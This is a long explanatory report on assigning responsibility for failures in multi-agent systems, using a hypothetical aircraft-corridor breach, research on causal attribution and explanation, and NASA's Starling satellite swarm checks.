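The degree measures how close an action came to being decisive, so the degrees need not add up to 1. The Shapley shares add up to 1 because they divide a single breach. An insurer would want the shares to split a repair bill, while an engineer would want the degree to assess whether a change to one aircraft would have helped.

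Both numbers fall as the breach gets worse. Twenty aircraft in a corridor for two are far more dangerous than three, yet each aircraft's responsibility is much smaller. The same effect occurs in elections. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives each voter in a 1001–0 victory a degree of responsibility of only 1/501.

### When the other aircraft react

The three-aircraft case is simple only if D stays out whatever the others do. Suppose instead that D follows the rule and decides last, after A's and B's messages have reached it but before C's has. Its record shows two inside, so it stays out. The auditor reruns the incident with the same message delays, changing one decision each time:

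| Change | What D does | Aircraft inside |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | Its record shows only B, so it enters | B, C and D |
| B stays out | Its record shows only A, so it enters | A, C and D |
| C stays out | Its record shows A and B, so it stays out | A and B |

Now only C's entry passes the but-for test, because D enters in the reruns that leave out A or B. If C's message had reached D in time, D would have stayed out in all three reruns and all three entries would have passed. The auditor therefore needs to know when the message arrived, even though in the actual flight D would have stayed out whenever it arrived. D's recorder also has to log D's decision to stay out.

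Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) developed a method for cases like this in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They use the model that Bernstein and colleagues studied, in which each agent acts on its own partial observations. The method treats all the chance events in an incident, such as message delays, as the "context". The auditor changes an action, keeps the context the same and lets every agent follow its own rule from there.

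Keeping A out prevents the breach only if D also stays out, as D did in reality. Under a plain but-for test, A's entry and D's decision would together count as a cause, so D would be partly blamed for correctly staying out. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead classify an action as a "contingency" if its agent would have had different information in the rerun. A's entry is then a cause, on the condition that D stays out. With two actions to fix, A's degree of responsibility is 1/2, as is B's, while C's is 1 and D's is 0.

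They tested their definition on a card game in which two agents bid cards for prizes against two opponents. The researchers searched for sets of up to four card choices that would have turned a loss or a draw into a win. One five-round game that ended 0–0 had 19 combinations of causes, alternative plays and contingencies. Across 250 games, they found that the but-for test and an influential definition by Halpern and Pearl often labelled actions as causes when they should have been labelled contingencies. Correcting these labels changed the agents' responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the measure.

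Those changes are maxima, and the researchers judged the labels by their own criteria. Nobody has an independent answer to who was responsible for losing a card game. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of definition matters, but weaker evidence that the researchers' definition is the right one.

### The cost of looking for causes

The 2022 experiments used an exhaustive search of every possible set of changes, which soon becomes impractical. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, used a tree search that concentrates on promising changes and skips those that can't affect the answer. In a ten-card version of Euchre, an exhaustive search of one lost game could take more than 10 billion simulated steps, while the tree search found the exact degrees of responsibility in at most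 420,000.

That is a large saving, but the game has only two agents making ten decisions each. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of those 20 decisions. If twenty aircraft each made 100 decisions, there would be about 660 billion ways to choose four.

The limit of four changes, which this study kept, can also be too low for a swarm. If all 20 aircraft fly into the corridor, 18 would have to stay out to prevent the breach. A search limited to four changes would find no cause and give every aircraft a degree of zero.

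Missing information is a separate problem. When the researchers hid the chance events, the method had to estimate them from the agents' behaviour, using ten samples per game. In more than 75% of runs, the estimated degrees of responsibility were within 0.25 of the true values, a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers concluded that even unlimited computing can't recover the exact degrees when the evidence contains too little information about the chance events. In the corridor, logged arrival times would replace much of this estimation, but if the aircraft never sent a message, no log can show how long it would have taken to arrive.

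### Allowing for what each agent could have done

In Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent's share also depends on how well it could have prevented the outcome. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. For each group of cars, the method keeps that group's actual choices and calculates the lowest crash probability the others could have achieved:

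| Cars that still don't brake | Lowest crash probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

If the first car doesn't brake, the risk rises by 0.48 when the second car brakes and by 0.8 when it doesn't. The average of these, 0.64, is the first car's Shapley share. If the second car doesn't brake, the risk rises by 0.08 when the first car brakes and by 0.4 when it doesn't, so the second car's share is 0.24. The first car's share is larger because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is risk that neither car could have avoided.

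Mu and Najib also claim that an agent's share never falls when the outcome becomes broader, as long as the broader outcome is avoidable, but this isn't true in general. Suppose A and B both enter the corridor. Each has a share of 1/2 in the outcome "A and B are both inside". The outcome "A is inside" is broader, since it holds whenever both are inside, but B's share in it is zero.

A more practical difficulty is that the method compares agents' actions with strategies that can use the full state of the system, which real aircraft don't know. In the corridor, C would receive a share of the responsibility for not staying out, although its record contained no reason to stay out.

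For each aircraft, the calculation covers every possible group of the other aircraft, which means 8 groups when there are four aircraft and 524,288 when there are twenty. Each group requires a separate analysis of a model that itself grows exponentially with the number of aircraft. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but the calculation can still take a long time.

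Dividing responsibility among individual actions takes even more computation. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns each action at each step a Shapley share of the risk above a safe baseline. Four agents acting over ten steps take 40 actions, so calculating one action's exact share requires averaging over about 550 billion subsets of the other 39. An auditor would have to estimate the shares from a sample of these subsets.

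### Responsibility and blame

C's entry was decisive, but C could not have known that. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which averages an agent's responsibility over all the situations it considered possible. Chockler gives the example of ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. Only one has live ammunition, and none of them knows which. That marksman's responsibility is 1 and everyone else's is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

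Suppose C's entry would be decisive only if an aircraft it hadn't heard from was inside, and C estimated a 5% chance of that. C's blame is then 0.05, although its responsibility is 1. If radio trials had already shown that the true chance was 30%, the auditor would want to know who programmed C to assume 5%.

None of these measures establishes moral or legal blame. Mu and Najib don't attempt to formalise moral responsibility, on which they see no clear consensus. The measures also leave out anyone who isn't in the model. Suppose all four aircraft enter, and the auditor adds to the model the engineer's choice between the message rule and the permit rule. The permit rule would have let at most two aircraft enter, so that one choice has a degree of responsibility of 1, while each aircraft's entry still has 1/2. The auditor could also add the commander who approved the mission. Whether the engineer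 or the commander was negligent depends on what they knew and what their duties were, and the law determines who must answer for a weapon.

### Automated attribution for language-model agents

Researchers have also tried to automate the auditor's work for groups of language models that cooperate on tasks such as web research. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems. For each log, three experts identified the agent most responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error.

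The experts spent about 84 hours on this, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial answers. The study's analysis by log length covered logs of up to 130 steps. If twenty aircraft each sent a message to the other 19 once a second, they would log 228,000 received messages in ten minutes, too many for anyone to audit by reading.

Zhang and colleagues then had a language model find the errors in three ways. These are averages over both types of system in the benchmark, with and without the correct answer to the original task:

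| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time until an error appears | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half of the log with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's headline accuracies, 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the decisive step, come from different methods. The method that was best at finding the agent did worse than random guessing at finding the step. All three methods identified the step with close to 0% accuracy in the longest logs. They were more useful when applied across many failures. In one five-agent system, all three correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often. That helps a developer decide what to fix, but it doesn't help an auditor investigate a single incident.

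The main results used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so they don't show what current models can do. The benchmark's definition of a decisive error is a more lasting obstacle to using it for swarms. A decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the corridor, nobody made a mistake. If the auditor treated every entry as a possible mistake and kept D's decision fixed, the decisive error would be A's entry, even though the corridor was empty at the time.

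An auditor who wants to know what would have happened without B should rerun the recorded software rather than ask a language model, even a newer one, to predict the outcome. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict whether a team would still succeed without certain agents, then removed those agents and ran the team again. On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model expected success and the team failed. GPT-5.4 predicted no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

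The type of change also affects which agents seem important. When Lu and colleagues removed agents from teams with a coordinator, importance was concentrated in a few roles, because a team can't function without its coordinator. When they kept the agents' roles but gave them a different language model, importance was spread more evenly. Likewise, in the corridor case, removing C from the mission tests something different from giving C better software.

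They also found that removing one agent at a time identified the important agents about as well as Shapley values did, with between a half and a twelfth of the computation. This result concerns average performance over many tasks. In the single incident where all four aircraft enter the corridor, removing one at a time would give every aircraft a score of zero.

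## Explaining a group's decisions to people

Once the auditor works out how three aircraft ended up in the corridor together, she has to explain it to other people. They may ask why C entered, why the group exceeded its limit, or why C didn't wait, and each question needs its own answer. In the recorded incident, B sent "inside" at 12:04:06, C entered at 12:04:08, and B's message reached C at 12:04:09.

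| Question | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Why did C enter? | C's record showed only A inside, and an aircraft may enter when its record shows fewer than two. |
| Why were three aircraft inside? | A, B and C all followed the same rule, which doesn't require an aircraft to check that its record is up to date. C entered before it heard that B was inside. |
| Why didn't C wait? | Under the rule, it had no reason to. If B's message had arrived two seconds earlier, C's record would have shown two aircraft inside and C would have waited. |

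The right amount of detail depends on what the person has to decide. An operator has seconds to decide whether to hold D back, so she needs something like "Three inside, C's information was out of date, hold D until two have left". Luckcuck and colleagues recommend shorter explanations in an emergency, because reading a long one could use up the time left to prevent an accident. An engineer who wants to fix the rule needs the software version, the message delays and a way to reproduce the breach. An investigator needs the evidence behind each statement, including the clock errors and any missing logs.

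People may also fail to ask about the real cause. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, surveyed 26 swarm experts about an imagined drone swarm searching for hurricane survivors. In one scenario the swarm suddenly stopped, and in another it missed a casualty. The experts' explanations mentioned communication problems 19 times, but only six of their questions were about communication, compared with 18 about agreement within the swarm, such as how many robots had detected a casualty. An operator with the same habits might never ask when B's message arrived, so a display should show late messages automatically.

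### Reading reasons from a program

When an agent's program consists of beliefs, goals and plans, software can use the program and a log of which conditions held to list the goals, beliefs and preferences behind an action. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) describes an agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that Ann, whose office also has coffee, was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

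If the person asks why the agent got its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the software keeps only two parts of the explanation, that the agent's own card was available and that the agent preferred to use it. It drops whatever doesn't help to explain the choice between the two cards. Such answers are called contrastive, and they suit people because someone who asks "why" usually has an alternative in mind, even if they don't state it.

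Luckcuck and colleagues also want robots to answer questions about things they haven't done. An inspector might ask a rover in a nuclear store why it can't go to a certain point. The rover would try out the instruction without moving and reply that the point is too close to a storage drum. They haven't yet built this design, which sends all of the robot's information through one central component. Each aircraft in a swarm could have such a component, but it could explain only that aircraft's decisions.

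If the group has a joint plan, software can answer a contrastive question by computing a second plan. Suppose a planner has put A and B in the 12:00 slot and C and D in the 12:20 slot, and an operator asks why C isn't in the first. The software finds the best plan that puts C in the first slot under the same limits, compares it with the original, and reports that A or B would have to move to 12:20. Experts surveyed by Naiseh and colleagues asked questions of this kind, such as why one cluster of robots was better suited to a task than another. Aircraft that follow the message rule have no joint plan to recompute, so an engineer would have to simulate the alternative.

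### Summarising learned behaviour

Neural networks contain no readable plans, so *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) presents software that summarises what the agents did. The software takes each agent's record of the tasks it completed in one run. It creates a box for each task, lists the agents that took part, and draws an arrow from each task to the next one the same agent completed. It then deletes arrows that longer paths make redundant.

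Suppose robot 1 clears rubble and then helps robot 2 lift a beam, and robot 2 then carries out a victim. The diagram shows that robot 1 cleared the rubble before robot 2 carried out the victim, although no robot did both jobs. If robot 3 puts out a fire alone, the diagram doesn't show whether that happened before or after the other tasks.

Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram contains every agent's tasks in the right order. Their software also uses the diagrams of many simulated runs to answer questions about when agents do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. It looks for the shortest logical condition that separates the cases where the agents did the task from the others. The answer uses "must" for conditions whose order is known and "may" for the rest. For example, task A must be complete, and task B may need to be.

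These summaries can fail for large groups. The paper suggests showing users the most frequent diagram, but in a search-and-rescue test with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. In a warehouse test with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. The size comparison also overstates the method's advantage, because the nine-robot diagram has eight boxes but covers only one run, while the alternative has 534 and covers all 100.

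For the corridor, the method would show four crossings but not their order, because the aircraft never share a task. The messages between the aircraft would establish some of the order, as they do for a monitor, but the method doesn't use them.

### Simulating alternatives

A record of a group's actions doesn't show the reasons for them. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that uses simulation to search for those reasons. The software takes the recorded events, a question about one agent's action, and a model that can simulate the group. It rewinds to a point before the action, simulates 100 ways events could have continued, and records which of them include the action. It then ranks the other agents' actions by how well they predict the action in question, and compares the agent's rewards with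 and without that action. It presents the results in a short conversation, explaining, for example, that a self-driving car changed lanes to reach its destination sooner because the vehicle in front was slower.

The answer can depend on how far back the software rewinds. Suppose each corridor message has a 90% chance of arriving before C decides. If the software rewinds to before A's message arrived, C enters in about 19 of 100 simulations. A's message is late in ten of those and B's is late in ten, including one where both are late, so the software ranks the two delays equally. In the real incident, only B's message was late. If the software rewinds to just after A's message arrived, C enters in about ten simulations, and B's message is late in all of them.

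In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a language model chooses which alternatives to simulate. For instance, it can have the simulator remove a vehicle or make a vehicle turn at a given moment. After up to ten rounds of queries, it writes an explanation.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits an action's effect into the part that passes through other agents' reactions and the part that passes through the environment. This can reveal effects that cancel out. When the auditor reran the incident without A, D entered instead, so three aircraft were still inside. A's entry had added one aircraft directly and kept another out, because D reacted by not entering. A report that A's entry did not change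 the total would be accurate, but it would hide both effects.

In Reinecke and Schupp's method, the messages that components send to renegotiate their contracts also serve as explanations. Each message identifies which of a neighbour's values blocks the sender's goal and what range would be acceptable. In the corridor, D might be waiting because the "out" messages from A and B never arrived. D could send A a message that D can enter once its record lists A as "not inside", and A could then resend its "out" message. In a chain of n components, such an exchange takes at most n − 1 messages for each attempted fix. The method requires every component to have an exact model of how its neighbours' values affect its goal, and it produces a mathematical range that someone would still need to translate for an operator.

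### What happened when people used explanations

Studies with people have mostly measured understanding, preference or trust. For example, in *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people played a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help immediately.

| Study | Participants and task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boggess and colleagues, summaries | 20 people answered questions about a robot team | Summaries based on the diagrams, or a separate chart for each agent | 4.25 of 6 correct, against 3.1 |
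| Boggess and colleagues, answers | 21 people predicted what a robot team would do | Answers with "must" and "may", or merged answers for single agents | More correct predictions for all three kinds of question, and higher ratings |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | 200 people rated explanations of a self-driving car | Software's explanations, or the best-rated ones by other people | Software rated at least as highly |
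| Webb and colleagues | 38 people played the firefighting game | Refusal with or without an explanation | Similar initial loss of trust, better recovery with an explanation |

The second study by Boggess and colleagues found very large improvements, but the merged answers left out the uncertain conditions, so participants who read them had less information. Participants in both of their studies were in their early twenties on average and answered online surveys, which is very different from running a swarm under pressure.

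Gyevnar and colleagues also found that people who had already read explanations trusted self-driving cars slightly more. Only five of the 30 explanations available for each scenario came from the software, so this result is only weak evidence of how the software's own explanations affect trust.

Naiseh and colleagues describe a 100-person study of swarm displays in which people preferred different displays for different tasks. The options included a heat map of the area covered and a display of individual points. They also describe an experiment by Mualla and colleagues that compared no explanation, an explanation from every agent, and a filtered set of explanations. People preferred the filtered set, which also led to more trust and understanding.

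Winikoff's 2026 results are less favourable to explanation. They include some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers and trusted the system more after reading them. But explaining had no clear benefit overall, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. This fits a worry among the experts in Naiseh and colleagues' study, one of whom said that reading an explanation in an emergency could distract operators and slow their reactions.

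Explanations are better judged by whether people rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone operators, measures this by logging each decision before and after the operator sees the system's advice and explanation. It measures how often operators switched when they were wrong and the system was right, and how often they kept their correct answer when the system was wrong. If an explanation makes operators switch more often in both cases, it has persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad.

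### Testing whether an explanation is true

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the behaviour. Suppose an officer tells the commander that C entered because a jammer delayed B's message. An engineer can test this simple, plausible explanation by rerunning the recorded software with a model of the radio and no jammer. If the message still takes three seconds and C still enters, the explanation is wrong.

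A thorough test also checks what an explanation leaves out. If C entered because its record showed only one aircraft inside, changing the record to show two should keep C out. If changing something the explanation doesn't mention, such as C's fuel level, also changes the decision, the explanation has left out a cause.

Even an explanation taken directly from an agent's program can be wrong. When an agent had several options, Winikoff's basic method infers that the agent preferred the one it chose. The method would give the same explanation for an agent that had no preference and picked at random. Rerunning the choice many times would reveal the mistake. Winikoff notes that designers can make the stated preferences more precise by adding explicit values to the program.

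Gyevnar and colleagues increased the number of vehicles in one of their driving scenarios to 20. Most of the 180 possible causes then had no influence on the car, but the software still found the important ones. Its explanations also agreed with those of experts in all four scenarios, although the expert explanations came from an earlier paper by one of the researchers. The ratings from 200 people are not evidence that the explanations were faithful, because people who watched animated videos couldn't check how the car had made its decision.

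Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what an agent will do. Gyevnár and colleagues tried this with five language models writing the explanations and another one making the predictions. These are averages over the five:

| Explanation given | Correct goal | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 53% |
| Written without the simulator | 52% | 53% |
| Written with the simulator | 65% | 57% |

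The explanations written without the simulator were no more useful than no explanation. Using the simulator raised correctness scores for all five models but lowered preference scores for three. Those preference scores fell even though the researchers used the best of several rounds for the simulator version, chosen partly by that score. A language model did all the judging, and it often marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances that people might not want. The accuracies also appear to come from only 22 questions per model, so the gains are uncertain.

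Finally, an explanation can be faithful but out of date. "One aircraft inside" may correctly describe the information C had three seconds ago but mislead an operator now. One of Naiseh and colleagues' experts suggested hiding outdated explanations. Showing how old they are would be better, because an operator who sees nothing may assume that nothing has changed.

### Whether reliability matters more

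A sceptic could argue that effort spent on explanations would be better spent on testing. Thousands of representative missions without a failure are a better reason to trust a swarm than a convincing explanation of each decision. Explanations can also increase trust without making the system safer. Luckcuck and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can compensate for mildly undesirable behaviour, but this helps only if the behaviour is harmless.

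A simple calculation shows when the sceptic is right. Suppose an operator faces yes-or-no decisions, gets 80% of them right on her own, and makes mistakes independently of the system:

| System is right | Result if she always accepts its answer | Result if she always picks the right side when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |

If a system is right 99.9% of the time, even perfect explanations would prevent only eight of the roughly ten errors it makes in 10,000 decisions. If jamming reduces its accuracy to 60%, an explanation that merely persuades the operator to accept its answers makes her less accurate than she would be alone, while one that reveals its mistakes could raise her accuracy to 92%.

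Testing can establish the 99.9% figure only for conditions like those in the tests, so operators need explanation as well as reliability. The explanation can be brief, but it should show how old the information is, which reports are missing, and whether conditions are outside the tested range. The user studies don't show that this explanation would help an operator catch more of a swarm's mistakes, so developers should test whether it does before relying on it.

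The choice is less stark for engineers because they can use explanations to make the system more reliable. An engineer who learns that C entered because it relied on outdated information can replace the message rule with permits, then test the new rule.

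## How autonomous spacecraft swarms have been checked

NASA's Starling mission put a distributed autonomous system of four small satellites into orbit and recorded their decisions. *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports that the satellites were launched in July 2023 to an altitude of about 575 km. One experiment let them choose their own scientific observations, and another was meant to let them change their own orbits. The team let the observation software run freely because a bad choice could only waste a measurement, but put several checks between the manoeuvre plan and the thrusters because a bad manoeuvre could cause a collision.

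### Dividing up the GPS satellites

The observation experiment measured electrons in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. GPS satellites broadcast on two frequencies, and electrons along the path delay one more than the other. A Starling spacecraft can use this difference to estimate the number of electrons between itself and any GPS satellite in view. The team artificially limited how many GPS satellites each spacecraft could select (four in the published plans) so that the group had to divide the work.

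Adams, Frank and colleagues, in *Advancing Autonomy in Distributed Space Systems*, describe how the software did this. Once a second, each spacecraft sent the others its rewards for observing the GPS satellites in its view. It then used everyone's rewards to work out a plan for the whole group. Let oᵢⱼ be 1 if spacecraft i observes GPS satellite j, and let cⱼ be 1 if at least b spacecraft observe j, where b is usually 1. The software looked for the plan with the highest value of

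α Σ [β eᵢⱼ + (1 − β) xᵢⱼ] oᵢⱼ + (1 − α) r Σ cⱼ

The "explore" reward eᵢⱼ grows with the distance to the GPS satellite, and the "exploit" reward xᵢⱼ grows with the measured electron content. The group also earns a constant reward r for each GPS satellite it covers, and operators set α and β between 0 and 1 to weight each part. The resulting problem is a mixed-integer linear program, like those used to verify neural networks, and each spacecraft solved it with a general-purpose solver.

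(The paper's printed constraints set cⱼ to 1 only when *more than* b spacecraft observe j. With b = 1, that would reward spacecraft for duplicating each other's work. The flight plans mostly avoid duplication, so this is probably a misprint.)

The spacecraft were supposed to reach the same answer by solving the same problem with the same information, without voting or negotiating. Only three of them took part, because Starling-1 couldn't get the new software. A radio fault prevented the team from sending it from the ground, and the other spacecraft couldn't pass it on because the radio links between them couldn't reliably carry files larger than 50 kilobytes.

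Here are the three plans for one second in March 2024, with the GPS satellites identified by number:

| Plan made by | Starling-2 observes | Starling-3 observes | Starling-4 observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-2 | 16, 17, 27, 30 | 8, 9, 14, 21 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| Starling-3 | 16, 17, 27, 30 | 9, 14, 21, 22 | 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Starling-4 | 16, 17, 27, 30 | 8, 9, 14, 21 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |

If each spacecraft follows its own plan, none of them observes GPS satellite 8, because Starling-3 and Starling-4 each leave it to the other. The mistake did no harm in this experiment because every spacecraft sent all its GPS data to the ground, regardless of what it had selected.

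### How often the plans agreed

The team counted the spacecraft as agreeing in any second when all three had the same plan. In the telemetry it analysed, they agreed in 893 of 2,709 one-second cycles, or 33%. Miller and colleagues report that agreement returned after 2.04 seconds on average and 46 seconds at worst. The goal was five minutes, and up to 22 minutes was acceptable. Caleb Adams, who manages the autonomy project, said in SpaceNews' *NASA boosts science objectives for Starling swarm* (2025) that the satellites took two to six seconds to agree after a change of plan.

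Both flight papers give the interval as 01:14:57 to 02:50:38, which is 5,741 seconds, more than twice the number of cycles they count. Neither explains the difference. Both mention gaps in the telemetry, because the spacecraft didn't send their data down in order, so the team most likely counted only the seconds for which it had data from all three. If so, the 33% is a fair description of those seconds. Over the whole interval, the share of seconds in which the spacecraft agreed could be anywhere from 16%, if they disagreed in every missing second, to 68%, if they agreed in every one.

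The average of 2.04 seconds is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. The spacecraft disagreed in 1,816 one-second cycles, so an average disagreement of 2.04 seconds implies about 890 separate disagreements. That is almost one for every second of agreement, so agreement would hardly ever have lasted longer than a second. But the papers say agreement often lasted a few seconds, and Adams and colleagues print a case that lasted four. Perhaps the average counts two agreeing seconds in a row as a disagreement of zero length, in which case the real disagreements were longer. For example, if agreement typically lasted two seconds, disagreement typically lasted about four, which is still far better than the five-minute goal.

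One published example doesn't quite match its description. Adams and colleagues show the plans over five seconds in which several GPS satellites passed out of view, and say that the spacecraft agreed again in the fifth second. In the table for that second, two of the plans have Starling-2 observing GPS satellite 7, but the third has it observing satellite 17. A missing digit would explain the difference.

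### Agreement and correctness

Agreement among the three Starling spacecraft is good evidence that their messages were getting through and that the software gave the same answer to the same problem on each spacecraft. It is weak evidence that the answer was good, because the spacecraft weren't independent. They ran the same software on shared data, so a wrong measurement or a software bug could give all three the same bad plan.

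In the flight data, for example, the plans made by Starling-2 and Starling-4 in the middle of those five seconds both assigned Starling-3 to observe GPS satellite 22, which Starling-3 couldn't see at any point in that period. A majority vote would have approved this assignment. Adams and colleagues also report that, during the second shown in the table above, a plan was invalid because it assigned a GPS satellite that wasn't in view. The software corrected it one second later.

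A separate measure, coverage, better indicates whether the plans were useful. The group achieves coverage when each GPS satellite in view is selected by at least one spacecraft. It did so in 689 of the 893 seconds of agreement, or 77%. The other 204 seconds weren't necessarily failures, because three spacecraft with four selections each can't cover more than 12 GPS satellites, and sometimes 13 were in view.

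The best test would be to work out the ideal plan on the ground, using the complete data, and compare it with the plan the spacecraft chose. The team intended to do this, and could because every spacecraft sent down all its GPS data. Neither flight paper reports the result.

### Checks between a plan and the thrusters

The manoeuvre experiment was called ROMEO. Its software was supposed to estimate each satellite's orbit, plan small burns to keep the group in formation, and send the commands to fire the thrusters. Miller and colleagues describe these restrictions:

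- A plan for routine formation-keeping could change a satellite's speed by at most 0.6 m/s in total.
- No single burn could change it by more than 0.292 m/s.
- People on the ground had to check the plan for possible collisions and send a "go" before the satellite could carry it out.

Each attempt took up to 48 hours. The satellite made its plan an hour before the first radio contact of the day. The ground team screened the plan and sent permission to execute it 24 hours after the satellite had made it. A formation that drifts slowly can wait a day, but this process would be far too slow for avoiding a sudden obstacle. The filters for spacecraft inspection described earlier have to act within seconds.

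The first plan, on 1 February 2024, needed 4.56 m/s, more than seven times the limit. Later attempts reduced this to about 1.20 m/s, still above the limit. In March the software stopped producing plans.

To find the reason, the team compared the software's estimate of the orbit with a precise one made on the ground. The two estimates matched in the orbit's size and shape but differed in its tilt and orientation in space. The software was making an error converting positions from coordinates that rotate with the Earth to coordinates that don't. The team couldn't correct the error, so it bypassed that part of the software and used positions directly from the GPS receiver. The software then produced plans that met every limit.

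Even then, the team first ran the execution software with its control of the spacecraft disabled, and found that it was sending commands at the wrong times. At this altitude a satellite travels about 450 km in a minute, so a burn that is a minute late happens about 450 km from where it was planned.

| Fault | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| Plan used too much propellant | Numerical limit |
| Orbit had the wrong orientation | Comparison with a separate estimate made on the ground |
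| Commands went out at the wrong time | Trial run with commanding disabled |

Finding the three faults took three different checks. Checking whether the satellites agreed might have found none of them. For example, if all the satellites had made the same coordinate error, they could have agreed on the same wrong plan. The limits on speed couldn't catch the timing fault, because a burn of the right size stays within those limits even if it happens at the wrong time.

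No satellite executed an onboard plan during the primary mission, which ended in May 2024. The ground team kept the satellites in formation with manually commanded burns. NASA's *Swarming for Success* also states that the team had yet to demonstrate execution, and a presentation by Benz, in *Starling CubeSat Swarm*, attributes this to timing inconsistencies. However, NASA's *What is Starling*, revised in March 2026, lists the execution of formation-keeping manoeuvres among ROMEO's achievements in this phase. The flight paper is the better source because it is more detailed and explains why the satellites didn't execute the planned burns.

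### Checking a sequence of commands

The commands for the observation experiment also needed checking. Each spacecraft's timetable could contain more than 300 commands, and moving them all by 15 minutes took a great deal of work. Adams and colleagues built a tool, Splinter, that records the rules about how far apart in time commands must be and finds sets of rules that no timetable can satisfy.

The radios linking the spacecraft to each other had to be off during contact with the ground. Suppose one contact ends at 11:30 and the next begins at 12:00. If the spacecraft need five minutes to find each other and the experiment takes 30, the radios would have to stay on for 35 minutes, but only 30 are available. Splinter would report this conflict before anyone sent the commands. The mission team then had a day to verify the products on the ground. Miller and colleagues say the team tested command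 sequences on a simulator containing real spacecraft hardware.

A satellite that changes its own plan between ground contacts can't wait for a check on the ground. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2020) proposes a small program that checks the new plan on board. Like a run-time assurance filter, the program sits between an unverified planner and the equipment.

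The checker models each piece of equipment as a set of states, with the time needed to move between them. The model also includes conditions on when commands are allowed. For example, the modulator, which prepares data for transmission, may be switched on only when the amplifier is on, and the satellite must not start taking pictures while it points at the Sun, because sunlight could damage the instrument. The checker runs the command sequence through this model and rejects the sequence if any command breaks a condition.

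Suppose the amplifier takes three cycles of the onboard computer to switch on. If the planner switches on the amplifier at cycle 10 and the modulator at cycle 12, the checker rejects the sequence because the amplifier won't be ready until cycle 13. The checker accepts the sequence if the planner moves the modulator command to cycle 13.

This avoids the state explosion that makes model checking so hard. The satellite's equipment changes state only on command and takes a predictable time to do so, which means that a given sequence can produce only one run. The checker has to examine that run and no others. (The belief-based satellite controller was harder to verify because a model checker had to consider every combination of inputs the agent might receive.)

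Mussot and colleagues want the checker to be *sound*, so that every sequence it accepts is safe, and as *complete* as possible, so that it rejects few safe ones. Their main argument for soundness is that people can read the model. Three pages of requirements became two pages of model, which took a day to review. Software translates the model into Lustre, a programming language that existing certified compilers can turn into code for the satellite. People still need to review the translation into Lustre because the team hasn't proved it correct.

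The method can't detect a danger that the model leaves out. The published model omits memory addresses and the geometry of each picture, so the checker could approve a sequence that is safe for the satellite but photographs the wrong place. It might have missed Starling's timing fault for the same reason, since a burn can obey every rule about the equipment and still happen at the wrong point in the orbit. The paper reports no flight, and its example is a single satellite based on the specification of a ground test platform. Two satellites that each run a sound checker could still plan to pass through the same place at the same time.

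### Avoiding Starlink

Starling's extended mission dealt with that problem. It flew at the same altitude as SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and both fleets manoeuvred automatically. Newman and Hejduk say the two would risk colliding unless someone screened their planned manoeuvres first.

According to NASA, operators can take several days to plan and carry out a manoeuvre they arrange between themselves, so NASA and SpaceX designed a faster service. Operators submit their predicted paths, receive warnings of close approaches, and can formally accept responsibility for moving. SpaceX usually takes that responsibility when another operator shares its path. In this test, Starling accepted the responsibility, then planned and executed a manoeuvre autonomously.

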